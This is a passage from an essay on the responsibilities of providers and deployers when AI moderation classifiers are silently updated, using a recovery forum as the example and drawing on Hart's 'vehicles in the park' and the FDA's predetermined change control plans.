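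A notice shifts responsibility to the deployer only if it gives them useful information and they can act on it. "We may upgrade this model at any time" gives them little information and little to act on. Google's announcement of the Gemini redirect named both models, but by then paying developers could no longer test the old one on the same API. Even a long notice period does little for volunteers who cannot write a test script, unless the provider supplies a tool that compares the old and new versions for them.

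*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine AI providers and found that only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Six had terms that prohibited benchmarking or restricted competing products in ways that could discourage outside testing. Those clauses are probably not meant to stop a deployer from testing its own old posts, but a provider that expects customers to test should say plainly that they may. One person assigned the scores, although a co-author then audited the evidence.

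This position fits the control and knowledge conditions best, but it also invites arguments about how much responsibility each party bears. The provider will say that the forum could have tested, and the forum will reply that the provider should have known. In the worst case, the provider could not have foreseen the effect, the volunteers could not have detected the change, and nobody is to blame, but someone still has to release the member's post. Assigning the practical tasks in advance helps, so that the volunteers review complaints and the provider investigates unexpected flips whether or not anyone was at fault.

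### No update without consent

A stricter view is that no update should take effect until the deployer agrees to it. No prominent participant in the debate about classifiers seems to defend this view, so the following case for it is a reconstruction.

The volunteers tested a particular classifier, set a threshold for it and authorised it to apply their rule. The provider then replaced it with another. It is as if the forum had hired a moderator through an agency and spent a month teaching her its rule, and the agency then sent someone else under her name. Advance warning would have made the volunteers less surprised, but the agency would still have made the decision for them. If the agency needed their consent, they could refuse, and it would then have to offer a replacement they wanted.

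Hosts can keep old versions of a classifier available. Abraham and Bucknall report that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from its files, and lets customers keep calling earlier versions. A deployer that stores its own weights can, in practice, already refuse an update.

A rule requiring deployers to consent to updates must also cover those who never reply. If silence counts as agreement, the rule only requires notice and a chance to opt out, but if it counts as refusal, every neglected website stays on a classifier that may miss death threats in Finnish. The provider would also have to keep running each version for as long as any deployer wanted it. With two updates a year, it could be running 11 classifiers after five years, including the original. If the provider could retire old versions, deployers who refused an update would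 eventually have to leave the service.

A more workable version would let deployers choose when to switch to the updated classifier, up to a published end date, as OpenAI's moderation customers largely could in 2024 and 2025. Deployers could not veto the change, but they could delay switching until they had finished testing.

### Whether the rule had one correct reading

One can say that an update made a decision wrong only by comparing it with a correct decision. In a 1958 passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *legal theory*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether bicycles, roller skates or toy cars count as vehicles. Hart concluded that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". He later called this feature of rules open texture.

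The recovery forum bans sharing methods of self-harm. A post with step-by-step instructions is in the rule's core, and a post that says only "I'm back in treatment" is clearly outside the rule. The relapse post is in the penumbra because it mentions in passing how the member hid her relapse from her family. The rule's text did not settle whether to hold or publish that post, so neither classifier's decision was more faithful to the text. The update changed which of two reasonable readings the forum enforced.

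According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart's critic Lon Fuller went further, insisting that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. A parent on the forum might write, "She was hiding food in her napkin, so watch for that at dinner." A strict reader could block this because it describes a method of concealment, but anyone who knew that the rule was meant to protect people with eating disorders would probably leave it up.

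Some decisions about an open-textured rule are better than others. If the volunteers have reviewed 40 similar posts over two years and released all of them, their practice has largely settled what the rule means on their forum, and a member can fairly expect them to release the next one. The volunteers could still change their minds, since it is their rule. The provider's annotators do not have that authority unless the volunteers have left the question to them, as a deployer does when it relies entirely on the provider's "flagged" field.

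### When the new classifier is more accurate

Suppose the old classifier missed many posts that plainly gave instructions for self-harm, and the new one catches them. A member who posts such instructions now has them blocked under a rule that always banned them. No one seems to have wronged her, because she was never entitled to the old classifier's mistake. Some complaints about updates probably come from people who can no longer post what the rules already banned.

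The volunteers may still have a complaint about who was entitled to decide on the change. A bookkeeper who finds an error in a client's accounts should tell the client before correcting it, even if the correction is right. If nobody lost anything, the complaint is modest, and an apology and better notice next time would probably settle it. It is weaker still if the deployer asked the provider to use its own judgement.

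Deployers can have a more serious complaint if they relied on the old behaviour. Suppose the volunteers noticed that the old classifier scored posts about self-harm methods 0.15 too low. They wanted to hold posts that deserved at least 0.80, so they set the threshold at 0.65. The provider then corrects the error. Posts that deserve scores between 0.65 and 0.80 now get them, so the forum holds posts it meant to publish. The correction makes the forum's decisions less accurate because the volunteers had already compensated for the error.

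A new classifier can disrupt reasonable plans even when its decisions are correct. If the volunteers have time to review 20 posts a day and the classifier correctly holds 60, the queue will grow by 40 posts a day. Members whose posts break no rule will have to wait in the same queue.

| Complaint | Who can make it | Does it survive if the new classifier is more accurate? | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
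| The decision was wrong | The member or the forum | Only for posts it still gets wrong | Reverse the decision |
| The provider had no authority to make the change | The forum | Yes, unless the forum left the judgement to the provider | Notice and a choice of when to move |
| The change upset reliance on the old classifier | The forum, and members who followed its rule | Yes, if the reliance was reasonable | Time to adjust, with the old classifier still available |

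### Urgent fixes, evaders and free services

Providers sometimes have good reason not to wait. If a new code word for a dangerous method is spreading among teenagers, some could die during a 60-day notice period. The provider should fix the classifier at once, tell deployers at the same time and limit the change to the affected category. Abraham and Bucknall propose a general rule that would suit this case. It would require a provider that modifies a classifier to log and disclose the change within a fixed period. Until deployers have had time to test an urgent fix, the provider should answer for its side effects, because it chose not to wait. It should also explain afterwards why the fix was urgent, or it could be tempted to call every update an emergency.

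Public notices may also help people who want to evade the classifier. If a notice lists newly detected code words, evaders can stop using them. The provider can leave out the words and still give the date, the category and the share of decisions that changed in each direction. Sending the details only to deployers would be less effective at keeping them from evaders, because almost anyone can register for many of these services. A date and a category are of little use to evaders, who can already test a classifier by posting something and seeing whether it appears. News that a classifier has become worse at detecting threats is more useful to them, and a provider could reasonably delay publishing it while working on a repair.

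A company that offers a free service can reasonably refuse to pay compensation, since it would otherwise probably close the service. But if it encourages people to build on the service, it can foresee that an unannounced change will disrupt them, so it still owes them a warning. Whether the forum paid for the service also makes no difference to the member whose post it held.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

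US medical device regulation is a working example of agreeing changes in advance. Manufacturers of devices that use AI to monitor patients or assess skin lesions want to retrain the software as they collect more data. They normally need to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let them ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. They can then make the planned changes without a new submission each time.

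The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of a limited number of specific changes, including how often they will happen and whether they will be the same on every device.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

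The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three elements.

Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer should test each modified version against both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original matters because small changes add up. If a classifier could flip up to 2% of decisions at each update, ten updates could flip as many as 20% compared with the original, even though each update would pass a test against the one before. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer should also tell users in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance. The guidance itself is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan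 can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

The model also supports the distinction between accuracy and authority. A manufacturer needs the FDA's authorisation first even for retraining meant only to improve performance, which is one of the changes a plan can cover. But the plans are not an example of deployer consent, because the FDA, a public body with access to the evidence, decides on behalf of the hospital that uses the device and the patient it monitors.

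A classifier provider could borrow much of this. When a deployer signed up, the provider could promise to retrain at most four times a year and to keep the share of changed decisions on a fixed test set below 1% compared with the last version and 3% compared with the original. It could also promise to release any larger change under a new name with 90 days' notice. The deployer would agree once to a range of changes instead of approving each one, which largely solves the problem of deployers who don't respond to requests for approval.

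Other parts would not transfer well. No equivalent of the FDA approves ordinary moderation classifiers, so the provider's plan would be a promise that deployers could enforce by contract or an independent auditor could check. A medical device also has a defined use and an agreed reference standard, such as clinicians' diagnoses, whereas two forums can want opposite decisions about the same post. People who share self-harm methods also change their vocabulary to avoid detection, a problem that a device for examining skin lesions does not face. A plan for a classifier would therefore work better if it limited the effects of updates than if it listed every change in advance. A review on the FDA's scale would also be far too expensive for a free service used by volunteers.

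### The member

The member may not know that the provider exists, and has no contract with it. Requiring the deployer's consent to updates would not give her a say, because the volunteers could accept an update that saved them work but held more of her posts. She can realistically complain only to the forum, so the volunteers should answer to her first. The provider should give them the dates and known effects of its updates so that they can explain what happened. They could post a notice for all members, such as "Our filter changed on June 3, and some posts about relapse may take longer to appear."

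This arrangement works less well when many deployers use the same classifier. If the new version mistakes accounts of relapse for instructions, the recovery forum, a social network and a charity's support group may all hold the member's posts on the same morning. Each sees a handful of odd decisions and may correct its own, but none can easily see that the errors on all three services have the same cause. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a problem in one company's service can spread this way to everyone who builds on it.

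The provider is best placed to notice the pattern, so it has a responsibility to people like her that it cannot transfer to its customers by emailing them. Before an update, it should check whether posts by people describing their own illness or abuse are more likely to be blocked, and afterwards collect deployers' reports of such cases. It should also publish a dated history of its classifiers, so that the member or a group acting for her could at least find out that her posts began to disappear on the day the classifier changed.
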